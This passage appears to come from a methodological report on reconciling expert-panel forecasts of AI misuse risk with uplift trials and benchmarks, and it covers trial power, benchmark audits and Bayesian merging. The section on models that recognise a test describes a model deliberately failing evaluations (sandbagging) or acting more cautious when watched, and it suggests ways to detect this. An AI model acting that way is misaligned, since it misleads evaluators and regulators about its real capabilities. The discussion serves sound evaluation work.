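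But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong materials, including four whom Hong and colleagues had already counted as wrong, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 56 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate in the practical part was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. The true effect of better advice might be smaller than these rates suggest, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't show how many fewer mistakes people would have made without AI.

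Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect newer models could help novices more. They work at RAND and at SecureBio, which also took part in the computer study. Their reanalysis is a reason to repeat the trial, but it can't replace a new trial, because a beginner may still be unable to carry out the better advice a model gives in an old conversation.

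### METR's trial with software developers

Experts also overestimated how much AI would help programmers. In METR's trial from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took. Experts had forecast that AI would speed the developers up, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

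The developers' own impressions were no better. After the trial, they believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. METR (2026) notes in a later survey that they had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. An organiser who checked the experts' forecast by asking the developers would have wrongly concluded that the experts were right.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took ten of the original developers 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 47 new developers 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks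 on which AI probably saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but its data are only weak evidence of how much. Its other sources have the opposite bias, towards overstating the speedup. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a time-saving factor of 1.5 to 13 for seven of its technical staff in January 2026. This estimate covers only tasks they did with AI, and METR treats it as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

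In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked. Speed can increase more than value because people may use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have given it too much weight.

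The experts may therefore have been wrong about the tools of early 2025 but right about those of 2026. If an analyst had lowered her estimate of AI's usefulness after the first trial and not revised it again, that estimate could have been out of date within a year.

### Too high for trials, too low for benchmarks

In both cases with a panel forecast, the experts expected AI to help people more than the trial found. The laboratory panel's forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, and the forecast for the developers was a speed-up when the trial found a slowdown. An analyst couldn't use these errors to correct the next panel's forecast. Dividing by five might have fixed the laboratory forecast, but dividing the developer forecast would only have predicted a smaller speed-up.

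Forecasters have also overestimated the effects of experiments outside AI. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 100 research projects that together received 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with known results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. A panel might similarly be right about which of two AI models would help novices more, even if it overestimated both effects, but two trials are too few to test this for AI.

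Forecasts of benchmark scores, by contrast, have often been too low. The earlier biosecurity panel, whose median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities, predicted that AI would pass the virology test at least five years later than it did. Experts can underestimate what models can do and still overestimate what people can achieve with them, so an analyst shouldn't lower every forecast about AI just because panels overestimated the results of these two trials.

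Both trials also tested models that developers have since replaced. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and Active Site published the results six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though METR expects later trials could be quicker to set up. A repeat with models from 2026 would test the panel's new forecast of 7% and show whether the better advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found leads to more successful laboratory work.

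## Finding out why the panel and the tests disagree

Suppose a panel puts a risk at 20%, while an analyst working from test results gets 2%. The average is 11%, which is likely to be wrong whatever caused the difference. If the experts misread the question, the estimate should move most of the way to 2%. If the testers didn't elicit the AI model's full capabilities, the estimate should stay near 20% or go higher. So the analyst needs to find the cause before combining the numbers.

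### Two answers to different questions

Sometimes the panel and the tests only appear to disagree because their numbers refer to different things. The analyst can check by writing down the event, population and period behind each number, then restating both in the same terms.

The time period is the easiest to convert. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over ten years is equivalent to a risk of 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%, a year.

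Differences in population are harder to spot. The Active Site laboratory trial studied novices, and METR points out that it directly addressed only that threat. Suppose nine in ten would-be attackers are novices whom AI doesn't help, and one in ten has training and becomes 20 percentage points more likely to succeed with AI. Averaged over all attackers, AI raises the chance of success by two percentage points. A trial with novices would find no effect, even though a panel asked about all attackers would be right to estimate two points.

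The panel and the tests can also be measuring different events. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole project. A panel that estimates the risk of an epidemic has to consider all of these steps. If the two numbers agree once they refer to the same event, neither needs correcting.

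### Auditing the test

A wrong answer key lowers a model's score however good the model is. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, but it had been collecting errors only as it came across them. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, a month later, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

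The correction raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. The correction would therefore matter a great deal to a panel that had estimated the risk from a model scoring above 60%, but much less to someone comparing two models.

If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, and models never match a wrong key by accident, then

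observed score = (1 − e) × true score

If 30% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 63%, and no model can score above 70%. If scores stopped rising at 70%, people could mistake the benchmark's limit for a limit on AI ability.

Faults in a test can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

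The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks were broken, broken tasks that a model had passed made up at least 14% of the benchmark (80.3 − 65.9 = 14.4). But only 9.4% of the tasks had weak checking as the fault the engineers named most often, so models must also have passed tasks with misleading instructions or unstated requirements. They may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, or they may have seen the solutions.

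An analyst without OpenAI's resources can check a random sample of a benchmark's tasks. If 10% of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 30 would include at least one faulty task 96% of the time. The sample has to include tasks that the model solved, because an audit of failures alone finds only the faults that lower scores. The analyst can then rescore the model without the faulty tasks.

If the corrected score is close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and the score gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. The score is no longer a reason to lower the panel's estimate, and it doesn't show how much to raise that estimate.

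### What a trial could have detected

A trial that finds no significant effect may simply have been too small. Its statistical power is the probability that it would find a significant effect if AI really helped by a given amount. The number of people needed is roughly

people per group = (1.645 + z)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance test that looks only for a benefit from AI, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. For Hong and colleagues' planned success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, with 90% power, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 or so that they calculated.

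This table shows what trials of different sizes could detect with 80% power, starting from the actual 6.6% success rate without AI:

| People per group | Success rate with AI that the trial could detect | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27% | 4 times |
| 76 | 20% | 3 times |
| 250 | 13% | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 times |

A doubling could matter a lot for risk, but a trial would need 500 people to detect it reliably.

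Power also shows how strongly a null result counts against the panel. If the forecasters' medians of 12% without AI and 27% with it had been right, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 23% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no significant effect at least 95% of the time. The null result is therefore about four times as likely if AI doesn't help as if the panel was right. Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so for an effect of that size the ratio is 1.5. A null result should lower a panel's estimate only if the trial had a good chance of detecting the effect the panel expected. Once the results are known, the confidence interval is a better guide than the power, because it uses the actual counts.

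Searching the data for a significant result isn't a good substitute for a larger trial. Among the 64 people in each group who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded in growing cells (P = 0.025). The difference was not significant among everyone assigned to the groups (P = 0.059). Access to AI may have affected who kept attending, and one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance.

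### When the test understates what AI can do

Testers can get a low score from a capable model by giving it too little time or poor tools. In the discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone who had read one model's transcripts described how the model used extra resources to catch its own mistakes and try again. Testers can check whether their set-up lowered the score by rerunning some tasks with a better one. If the score rises, the analyst should use the higher score for any attacker who could build the same set-up.

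Users can also get less from a model than it is capable of. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices with AI help scored 25%. On another benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found full questions from that benchmark online, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

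Adding a group of skilled users to a trial, or running the model alone where the task allows it, would show how much of the model's capability users are missing. More practice may not close the gap. In the laboratory trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text), but heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit from heavier use is possible but unproven.

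A trial may also have tested models that are now out of date. GPT-5 became available to the laboratory participants with only about two weeks left. METR adds that other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. An analyst can run the trial's models and current models on the same tasks. If the current models do much better, the trial's null result is weak evidence about them.

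Safety training can lower a score too. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer, so the score didn't distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge. Testers should count refusals separately. Whether to correct for them depends on whether attackers could get around them. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

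### Models that recognise a test

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried that some models can tell when they are being tested. Such a model might deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks and look less capable than it is, or behave more cautiously than usual and look safer than it is.

Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks but recognises half of them as tests and fails those on purpose, so it scores 40%. Rerunning the benchmark or adding more tasks of the same kind would give the same 40% with a narrower uncertainty interval, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

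To check whether a model scores lower when it recognises a test, testers can rewrite some of the tasks to resemble ordinary requests and compare the scores. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. If the disguised tasks produce a higher score, the analyst should use that score. If testers can't disguise the tasks convincingly, a low score is weak grounds for overruling a worried panel.

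Uplift trials should be less exposed to test awareness than benchmarks, because the requests come from real people with real difficulties. If a model fails a benchmark but helps trial participants a great deal, test awareness is a plausible explanation. It can't explain why a model would score near the maximum on a benchmark but have no effect in a trial, unless the model also held back its help in the trial.

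### When the test overstates what AI can do

Models can score well because they have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that programming benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. By then, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

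An analyst can check whether a model has already seen the test tasks by writing new ones of similar difficulty and keeping them private. If the model solves 90% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones, the analyst should use the panel's estimate for a score of 60%.

Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. Testers can add obstacles one at a time, such as missing information or an active defender, and see how quickly the success rate falls. But a single test can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. The laboratory participants had equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, but they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, as an attacker could. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. An analyst therefore shouldn't adjust a trial's result up or down just because the trial was artificial.

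### Faults in the panel

Misread questions are easy to find. Organisers can ask each expert to restate the question in her own words, or to answer it a second time in another form. An expert who gives a 20% chance of at least one attack in a year but expects one attack every 50 years has made a mistake. The organisers should return both answers to her rather than choose between them.

To catch ignored baselines, they can ask first for the risk without AI, then for the risk with AI, and show both numbers together. Sometimes a test can supply the baseline. METR reports that specialists used to disagree strongly about how well novices would do without AI, and the laboratory trial has now measured this for one set of tasks. An expert who assumes that 30% of novices succeed unaided should explain why the trial's figure of 6.6% is wrong or doesn't apply.

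The organisers can also easily test for outdated knowledge by asking the experts what the best current models score on a few well-known benchmarks. Experts whose answers are a year behind need a briefing before they revise their estimates. If the experts have already seen the test results, the analyst must avoid counting those results twice later.

A shared source is harder to deal with. Suppose seven of ten experts rely on the same report and each estimate 30%, while the other three estimate 5%, 10% and 15%. The average is 24%, but counting the seven as one expert lowers it to 15%. Neither figure is clearly right, because seven experts who each checked the report's reasoning should count for more than one expert but less than seven independent ones. The analyst can publish both averages and have someone examine the report, since its quality matters more than the number of experts who cite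 it.

### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, an AI model solves 47 of 50 hacking tasks (94%). In a trial on a simulated network, 4 of 40 novices with the model succeed, compared with 3 of 40 without it. A panel of 12 experts gives a median probability of 20% that criminals using the model will cause an attack costing more than $500 million. The panel's estimate seems closer to the alarming benchmark result than to the reassuring trial result.

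The analyst first checks the wording of the panel's question and finds that it didn't specify a time period. Seven experts had answered for the next five years, and five experts had answered for the next year. When everyone answers again for the next 12 months, the median falls to 6%.

The three benchmark tasks the model failed to solve all have faulty answer keys, so it has in effect reached the maximum score. But solutions to many of the other tasks are online, and the model solves only 13 of 20 new, private tasks (65%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 85%). The model is skilled, but less skilled than its 94% benchmark score suggested.

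The trial is much less reassuring than it looked. With 40 people per group, it had about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Its result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from 0.3 to 5.6 times as likely. The transcripts also show that a third of the AI group hardly used the model.

Finally, the analyst looks at the experts' reasons. Eight of the 12 had relied on the 94% score. After learning about the private tasks, the panel lowers its median to 4%. The organisers also ask, for the first time, what the risk would be without AI, and the median answer is 2%.

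The panel's estimate no longer conflicts with the trial, because the panel now thinks that AI doubles an annual risk of 2%, and the trial could hardly have detected a doubling. Averaging the original 20% with an estimate of no effect would have put the risk at 10%, which no evidence supports. A real case would probably leave some disagreement unexplained. In this example, the obvious gap in the evidence is that nobody has tested the model with users as skilled as experienced criminals, so a trial with security professionals would be more useful than a second trial with novices.

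### Does elicitation mainly make up for poor tests?

Jackson and colleagues call expert elicitation partly a "compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design". Testers mostly design evaluations to be repeatable and comparable across models, which requires simple, controlled conditions. But risk models need numbers for opponents who adapt and for attacks with many steps, so experts estimate them. Jackson and colleagues warn that relying on experts too much shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement, which suggests that the best response to a disagreement is often to improve the test.

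The argument is convincing for anything a test could measure. One example is whether skill at hacking puzzles helps real attackers, which the two groups in the Cybench pilot disagreed about.

Tests can't measure some quantities. Nobody can randomly give some criminals access to AI and count how many decide to attack a hospital. Volunteers in a trial have agreed to attempt the task, so their behaviour doesn't show how many people would want to attempt it. Past crimes provide some evidence about intentions, but not about how people will respond to a tool that didn't exist at the time.

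These quantities can account for much of the uncertainty. Suppose the four factors in SaferAI's cyber risk models (attackers, attempts, success and damage) are independent and equally uncertain, and the 90% range for the total risk runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. Removing all uncertainty about the probability of success would only narrow the range to between about a seventh of the central estimate and seven times it.

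So better tests won't make elicitation unnecessary, but experts aren't necessarily good at estimating what tests can't measure. SaferAI's ransomware experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers, and specialists in hacking or virology have no obvious advantage in predicting who will want to cause harm. For those questions, organisers may need criminologists or intelligence analysts on the panel.

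## Merging a panel's estimate with test data

After an analyst has repaired the test, reworded the question and briefed the experts, some disagreement between the panel and the test usually remains. Bayes' rule can then combine the two, with the panel's distribution as the prior, the test result as the data and the posterior as the merged estimate. Touzet and colleagues suggest this for AI risk, with results from new model evaluations as the data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using benchmarks and staged attacks to inform the probabilities in a Bayesian network, with phishing as its example. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes starting from prior beliefs about an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, then updating continually as the deployed system interacts with its environment.

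No AI risk study appears to have done the full calculation for combining a human panel's distribution with trial data. The published results of the Active Site laboratory trial provide enough data to try it.

### Updating the forecast on the trial

The panel's median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, and Hong and colleagues report that 4 of 77 did. The beta distribution suits a success rate because its parameters behave like counts. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ (a + b), and a + b is its strength, the number of observations it is worth. After s successes in n attempts,

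Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

If we assume that the forecast is worth ten observations, the prior is Beta(2.7, 7.3), with a 90% range from 8% to 52%. Adding 4 successes and 73 failures gives Beta(6.7, 80.3), with a mean of 7.7% and a 90% range from 4% to 13%. The mean is a weighted average:

(10 × 27% + 77 × 5.2%) ÷ 87 = 7.7%

The trial largely determines the combined estimate because it has 77 observations, while the panel's estimate is assumed to be worth ten. Including the trial data also removes most of the disagreement within the panel. The same calculation gives 6.4% when it starts from the superforecasters' 16% and 9.2% when it starts from the virologists' 40%, so the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than three.

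The estimated effect of AI is more sensitive to the panel's forecasts. The panel forecast a 12% success rate for the internet-only group, where 5 of 76 succeeded. Combining the two, with the forecast weighted as ten observations, gives 7.2%. Although the AI group finished slightly behind in the trial, the merged estimates put it half a percentage point ahead, entirely because of the panel's forecasts. Hong and colleagues' pooled model of all five tasks also favours AI, with a 78% probability that it helps people complete the core tasks. An analyst who mainly cares about the effect of AI should ask the panel for a distribution of that effect instead of updating the two success rates separately.

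The 7.7% is the estimated success rate for novices like these, working with the same AI models in the same laboratory. The posterior predicts about six successes, give or take three, if Active Site repeats the trial with another 77 such novices. The estimate doesn't apply to newer models or trained attackers, and it is not the probability of an epidemic.

### How much the forecast should count

Here are the results for other strengths, all with a forecast of 27%:

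| Forecast worth | 90% range before the trial | Merged estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 3–62% | 6.5% |
| 10 observations | 8–52% | 7.7% |
| 25 observations | 14–42% | 10.5% |
| 50 observations | 17–38% | 13.8% |
| 100 observations | 20–35% | 17.5% |

Someone who picks the forecast's strength after seeing the trial can get almost any answer between 6% and 18%. A developer would be tempted to call the forecast weak, and a critic to call it strong. The experts should therefore set the strength themselves, before anyone knows the result. The analyst can estimate it from their ranges, using a table like this one, or ask how they would react to imaginary data. For example, an expert who forecasts 27% could say what she would forecast if the first ten novices all failed. Her forecast is worth ten observations if she would drop to 13.5%, and about 29 if she would drop only to 20%.

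Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, which makes their forecasts look stronger than they are. If earlier panels were overconfident, the analyst can lower the forecast's strength by a rule announced in advance. The report should then show the result for several strengths, as the table does.

Agreement between experts is a poor guide to how much weight their estimate should get. After learning the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' respondents forecast a success rate of 7% for a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. An analyst who treated that spread as the panel's uncertainty would give the forecast the weight of about 500 observations, when only 77 novices had ever tried the tasks with AI.

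The same revision, from 27% to 7% on this evidence, suggests that the panel gave its first forecast the weight of about seven observations, or fewer if respondents also expected the 2026 models to be better. This is a rough inference from group medians, but it makes a weight of ten a more reasonable assumption than 50.

Language models might supply priors where experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a framework in which language models write prior distributions for statistical models. Its developers validated it on well-structured tasks such as clinical classification, but the quantities in an AI risk model are much vaguer. Jackson and colleagues also cite a study that found such priors informative but unreliable in some respects.

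### Discounting an old trial

If the question is about AI models from 2026, the 2025 trial is still relevant, but an analyst may not want to count each participant as a full observation. Statisticians reduce the weight of older data with a power prior, which raises the probability of that data to a power between 0 and 1. For successes and failures, this means multiplying both counts by that power. At a quarter of their weight, 4 successes and 73 failures become 1 and 18.25. The merged distribution is Beta(3.7, 25.55), with a mean of 12.6% and a 90% range from 4% to 24%.

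The difference between 7.7% and 12.6% comes from a judgement about relevance, and one trial can't show whether a quarter is the right fraction. For a repeat with the same models, the analyst would have little reason to discount the trial. For newer models, the analyst could ask the panel how many participants in the old trial it considers as informative as one in a new trial, but repeating a few tasks with both generations of models would be better.

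Discounting treats a trial as a smaller one, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the trial measured the wrong thing. If 7,700 novices had taken part and 400 had succeeded, counting only a quarter of the data would still bring the estimate to 5.3%. When the trial's conditions differ from the real world in a way that affects every participant, adding participants doesn't remove the bias, and the analyst needs a separate term for it.

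### From the trial to the risk outside it

The second step links the trial to real attackers. It's easiest with ratios. Let the real ratio be the factor by which AI multiplies attackers' chance of success, and the trial ratio the corresponding factor among the novices. On a logarithmic scale,

ln(trial ratio) = ln(real ratio) + bias + chance error

The chance error comes from the small number of participants. The bias covers everything that makes the trial unrepresentative, such as the equipped laboratory, the eight-week limit and the participants' inexperience with AI. METR points out that nobody knows the direction of this bias, so a distribution centred on zero is a fair starting point. The width of the distribution expresses how far off the trial might be.

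If all three uncertainties follow bell curves on this scale, the trial gets a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + σ² + τ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the panel's distribution for the real ratio, σ that of the chance error and τ that of the bias. The merged estimate moves from the panel's value towards the trial's by that fraction of the distance.

In this invented case, a panel thinks that AI doubles an annual risk of 0.1%, with a 90% range for the ratio from 0.5 to 8. That makes s about 0.84. The trial's observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which makes σ about 0.61. If the risk rises in proportion to attackers' chance of success, the results are:

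| Possible bias (90% range) | Weight on the trial | Merged ratio | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1.09 | 0.11% |
| Factor of 2 either way | 56% | 1.18 | 0.12% |
| Factor of 10 either way | 23% | 1.61 | 0.16% |
| Factor of 100 either way | 8% | 1.86 | 0.19% |

Without the bias term, the trial result removes almost all of the extra risk that the panel attributed to AI. With a bias of up to a factor of 100, the estimate stays close to the panel's 0.2%. Both analysts accept the same trial result and the same panel, but they disagree about how much a laboratory exercise resembles an attack. This is the inference gap, which the bias term expresses as a number.

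A larger trial would change little in the third row. Even with unlimited participants and the same observed ratio, the merged ratio would only fall from 1.61 to 1.56, because recruiting more people reduces σ but not τ. Repeating the trial in the same laboratory has the same weakness, since both trials would share most of the bias. It would be more useful to change the conditions one at a time, for example by recruiting trained participants or allowing more time, and see how much the ratio changes. Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk among their priorities for future research.

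The real panel cut its median risk by a third when it learned the trial's result. In the invented model, a cut of that size corresponds to a possible bias of a factor of three to four in either direction. This range can't be read as the panel's actual view of the trial, because the risk the panel estimated included laboratory accidents and the model's other inputs are made up. Asking experts directly for a range for the bias would show whether they disagree about the trial or about something else.

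Analysts can sometimes estimate the error in their data instead of assuming it. Dong and colleagues did this for the flow of steel through the US economy in 2012. They interviewed eight experts, combined their distributions with Cooke's weights, and used the result as a prior, which they updated with data from a government agency and a trade association. Neither source gave error bars, so they treated the size of the errors as another unknown to estimate with Bayes' rule. The data narrowed the estimates of the steel flows, but a single year of data reduced the uncertainty about the errors only modestly, though several years reduced it more. Estimating the error is even harder for AI risk assessors, because the steel analysts had measurements of the flows they cared about, whereas nobody has measured the real ratio.

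### When the forecast and the data conflict

Bayes' rule will merge any prior with any data, even when the two can hardly both be right. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, propose a test to run first. The analyst uses the prior to calculate the probability of every possible result, then adds up the probabilities of those no more likely than the observed one. A small total means the data would have surprised anyone who believed the prior. In one of their examples, the prior is Beta(5, 20), the data are 9 successes in 10 attempts, and the total is about 0.0001.

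The laboratory trial contradicts a forecast of 27% if the forecast was confident, but not if it was tentative. If the forecast was worth ten observations, four or fewer successes had a probability of 3.9%, and results of 35 or more, which were individually just as unlikely, add another 12%. The total is 0.16, so there is no real conflict. The total falls to 0.01 if the forecast was worth 25 observations, and to 0.001 if it was worth 50. A flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, never conflicts with such data, so passing this check doesn't show that a panel knew anything.

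Evans and Moshonov advise checking the statistical model of the data before blaming the prior. They also note that enough data will overwhelm a bad prior, so some conflicts between the prior and the data are harmless. Some statisticians object that a prior expressing someone's sincere beliefs needs no check. Evans and Moshonov reply that the readers of a report should still know about the conflict, which seems right for a panel that advises a government.

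The check should use the prior rather than the posterior, which already reflects the data. With a forecast worth 50 observations, the prior gives four or fewer successes a probability of 0.06%. The posterior gives that result a probability of 3.9%, which looks far less alarming. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes several alternatives that statisticians have developed to avoid using the data twice.

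An ordinary beta prior can also hide disagreement between the panel and the trial. If the forecast is given the weight of 50 observations, the merged estimate is 13.8%, with a 90% range from 9% to 19%. This range excludes both the panel's 27% and the trial's 5.2%, but it doesn't show that the two sources disagreed. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that a single prior of this type is insensitive to conflict, and points to methods that use a set of priors. If the forecast's weight varies from 5 to 50 observations, the merged estimate varies from 6.5% to 13.8%. If 21 of the 77 had succeeded, which is close to the forecast, every weight in that range would give 27%. The spread of the merged estimates therefore shows how much the sources conflict. Nott, Wang and colleagues similarly note in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior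 Divergences* that we can expect the result to be robust to the choice of prior only when there is no conflict.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) argues that the response to a conflict should depend on its cause. If the experts misread the question, for instance, they should answer it again. If the analyst finds no fault, they can weaken the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) lowers the prior's strength until the conflict disappears, which for the trial would mean reducing it from 50 observations to about ten. The analyst should write down the sequence of weaker priors before the results arrive. Otherwise, the choice of prior will depend on the data, when it is supposed to be independent of them.

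Heavy-tailed priors make this adjustment automatically. They give more probability to values far from the forecast, so the forecast loses influence when the data are far from it and keeps its usual influence when they are close. A simple version for a success rate is a mixture, such as a 90% chance that the forecast should have a strength of 50 and a 10% chance that it is worthless, in which case all rates are equally likely. After 4 successes in 77 attempts, the probability that the forecast is worthless rises to 79%, and the merged estimate is 7.9% instead of 13.8%. With 20 successes instead, that probability falls to 2%, and the forecast keeps nearly all its influence.

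O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that in heavy-tailed models a conflicting source loses all influence as the conflict grows. They warn that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those in everyday use. Gagnon (2021) studies the approach for regression, a more practical setting.

Before using heavy tails, an analyst has to decide whether the panel's estimate or the trial should get less weight when the two disagree sharply. A heavy-tailed prior reduces the weight on the panel's estimate. A heavy-tailed bias term reduces the weight on the trial, because a surprising result then counts as evidence that the trial was unrepresentative. Both approaches work mathematically, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose between them. If the aim is to estimate the success rate in the trial, the panel's estimate should get less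 weight, because the trial measured what the panel forecast, but it's much less clear which should get less weight when estimating the risk of an epidemic.

### Treating the experts' answers as data

So far, the panel's distribution has served as the prior. The analyst can also start from her own prior and treat the panel's answer as a measurement with its own error. McAndrew and colleagues trace this "supra-Bayesian" approach to a 1974 paper by Morris. The supra-Bayesian is the real or imagined decision-maker who evaluates the experts.

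For example, suppose an analyst thinks that about 10% of novices with AI will succeed, with a 90% range from 2% to 37%, and then hears the panel's estimate of 27%. On the log-odds scale, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1. If she expects the panel's error on this scale to have a standard deviation of 0.8, she gives the panel's estimate 61% of the weight (1 ÷ (1 + 0.8²)), and her own estimate rises to 19%. If she also expects panels to overstate the odds of success in trials by a factor of two, she corrects for that first and ends up at 13%. She would then update her estimate on the trial result as usual.

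The advantage is that she has to state how reliable she thinks the panel is, and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. She can also allow for experts who share sources by assuming that their errors are correlated. The difficulty, as McAndrew and colleagues note, is that the answer depends on her choices, and statisticians have proposed many different formulas for the experts' errors. There is very little evidence here to guide the choice. The panel's forecast for the AI group implied odds of success nearly seven times the odds in the trial, but one overestimate can't establish how far off the next panel will be. Her own prior is a further complication, because a regulator who merges a panel's answer with her private opinion would have to defend both.

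### Averaging instead of updating

Many analysts would simply average the panel's estimate with the one from the tests. There are two common ways to do this. A linear average, which Stone proposed for experts' distributions in the early 1960s, adds the weighted probabilities. A logarithmic average multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. For the laboratory trial, with equal weights and a flat prior for the trial's own distribution, the methods compare as follows:

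| Method | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone, worth ten observations | 27% | 8–52% |
| Trial alone | 6.3% | 3–11% |
| Linear average | 17% | 3–46% |
| Logarithmic average | 8.7% | 3–16% |
| Bayes' rule | 7.7% | 4–13% |

The linear average doesn't account for how much data the trial collected. If 7,700 novices had taken part with the same success rate, its mean would fall only from 17% to 16%, while the other two methods would give about 5%. The linear average makes sense if the analyst believes that one of the two sources is wrong and can't tell which. The wide range from 3% to 46% describes that situation fairly well, but the mean doesn't, since neither source supports it as a good estimate.

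In this example, the logarithmic average is the same as applying Bayes' rule with half of each source's information, so its mean is close to that of the full Bayesian estimate but its range is wider. The wider range is too cautious if the panel and the trial are independent, but it can be sensible if they partly rest on the same evidence.

For rare harms, the two averages can be far apart. If a panel estimates an annual risk of 1% and a test-based model gives 0.01%, the linear average is about 0.5% and the logarithmic average about 0.1%. The linear average stays close to half the higher estimate however low the other one is. The logarithmic average has the opposite problem, because a single estimate of zero makes the average zero. A small trial with no successes would therefore make the combined risk zero if its raw success rate were used. Dong and colleagues consider linear averaging more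 conservative because it keeps every value that any expert finds plausible.

When estimating the risk of a catastrophe, it would be better to make the estimate as accurate as possible and apply any precaution afterwards, when deciding how much risk to accept. If someone chooses the linear average as a precaution, readers can't tell how much of the reported number is evidence and how much is caution.

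### Evidence the experts have already seen

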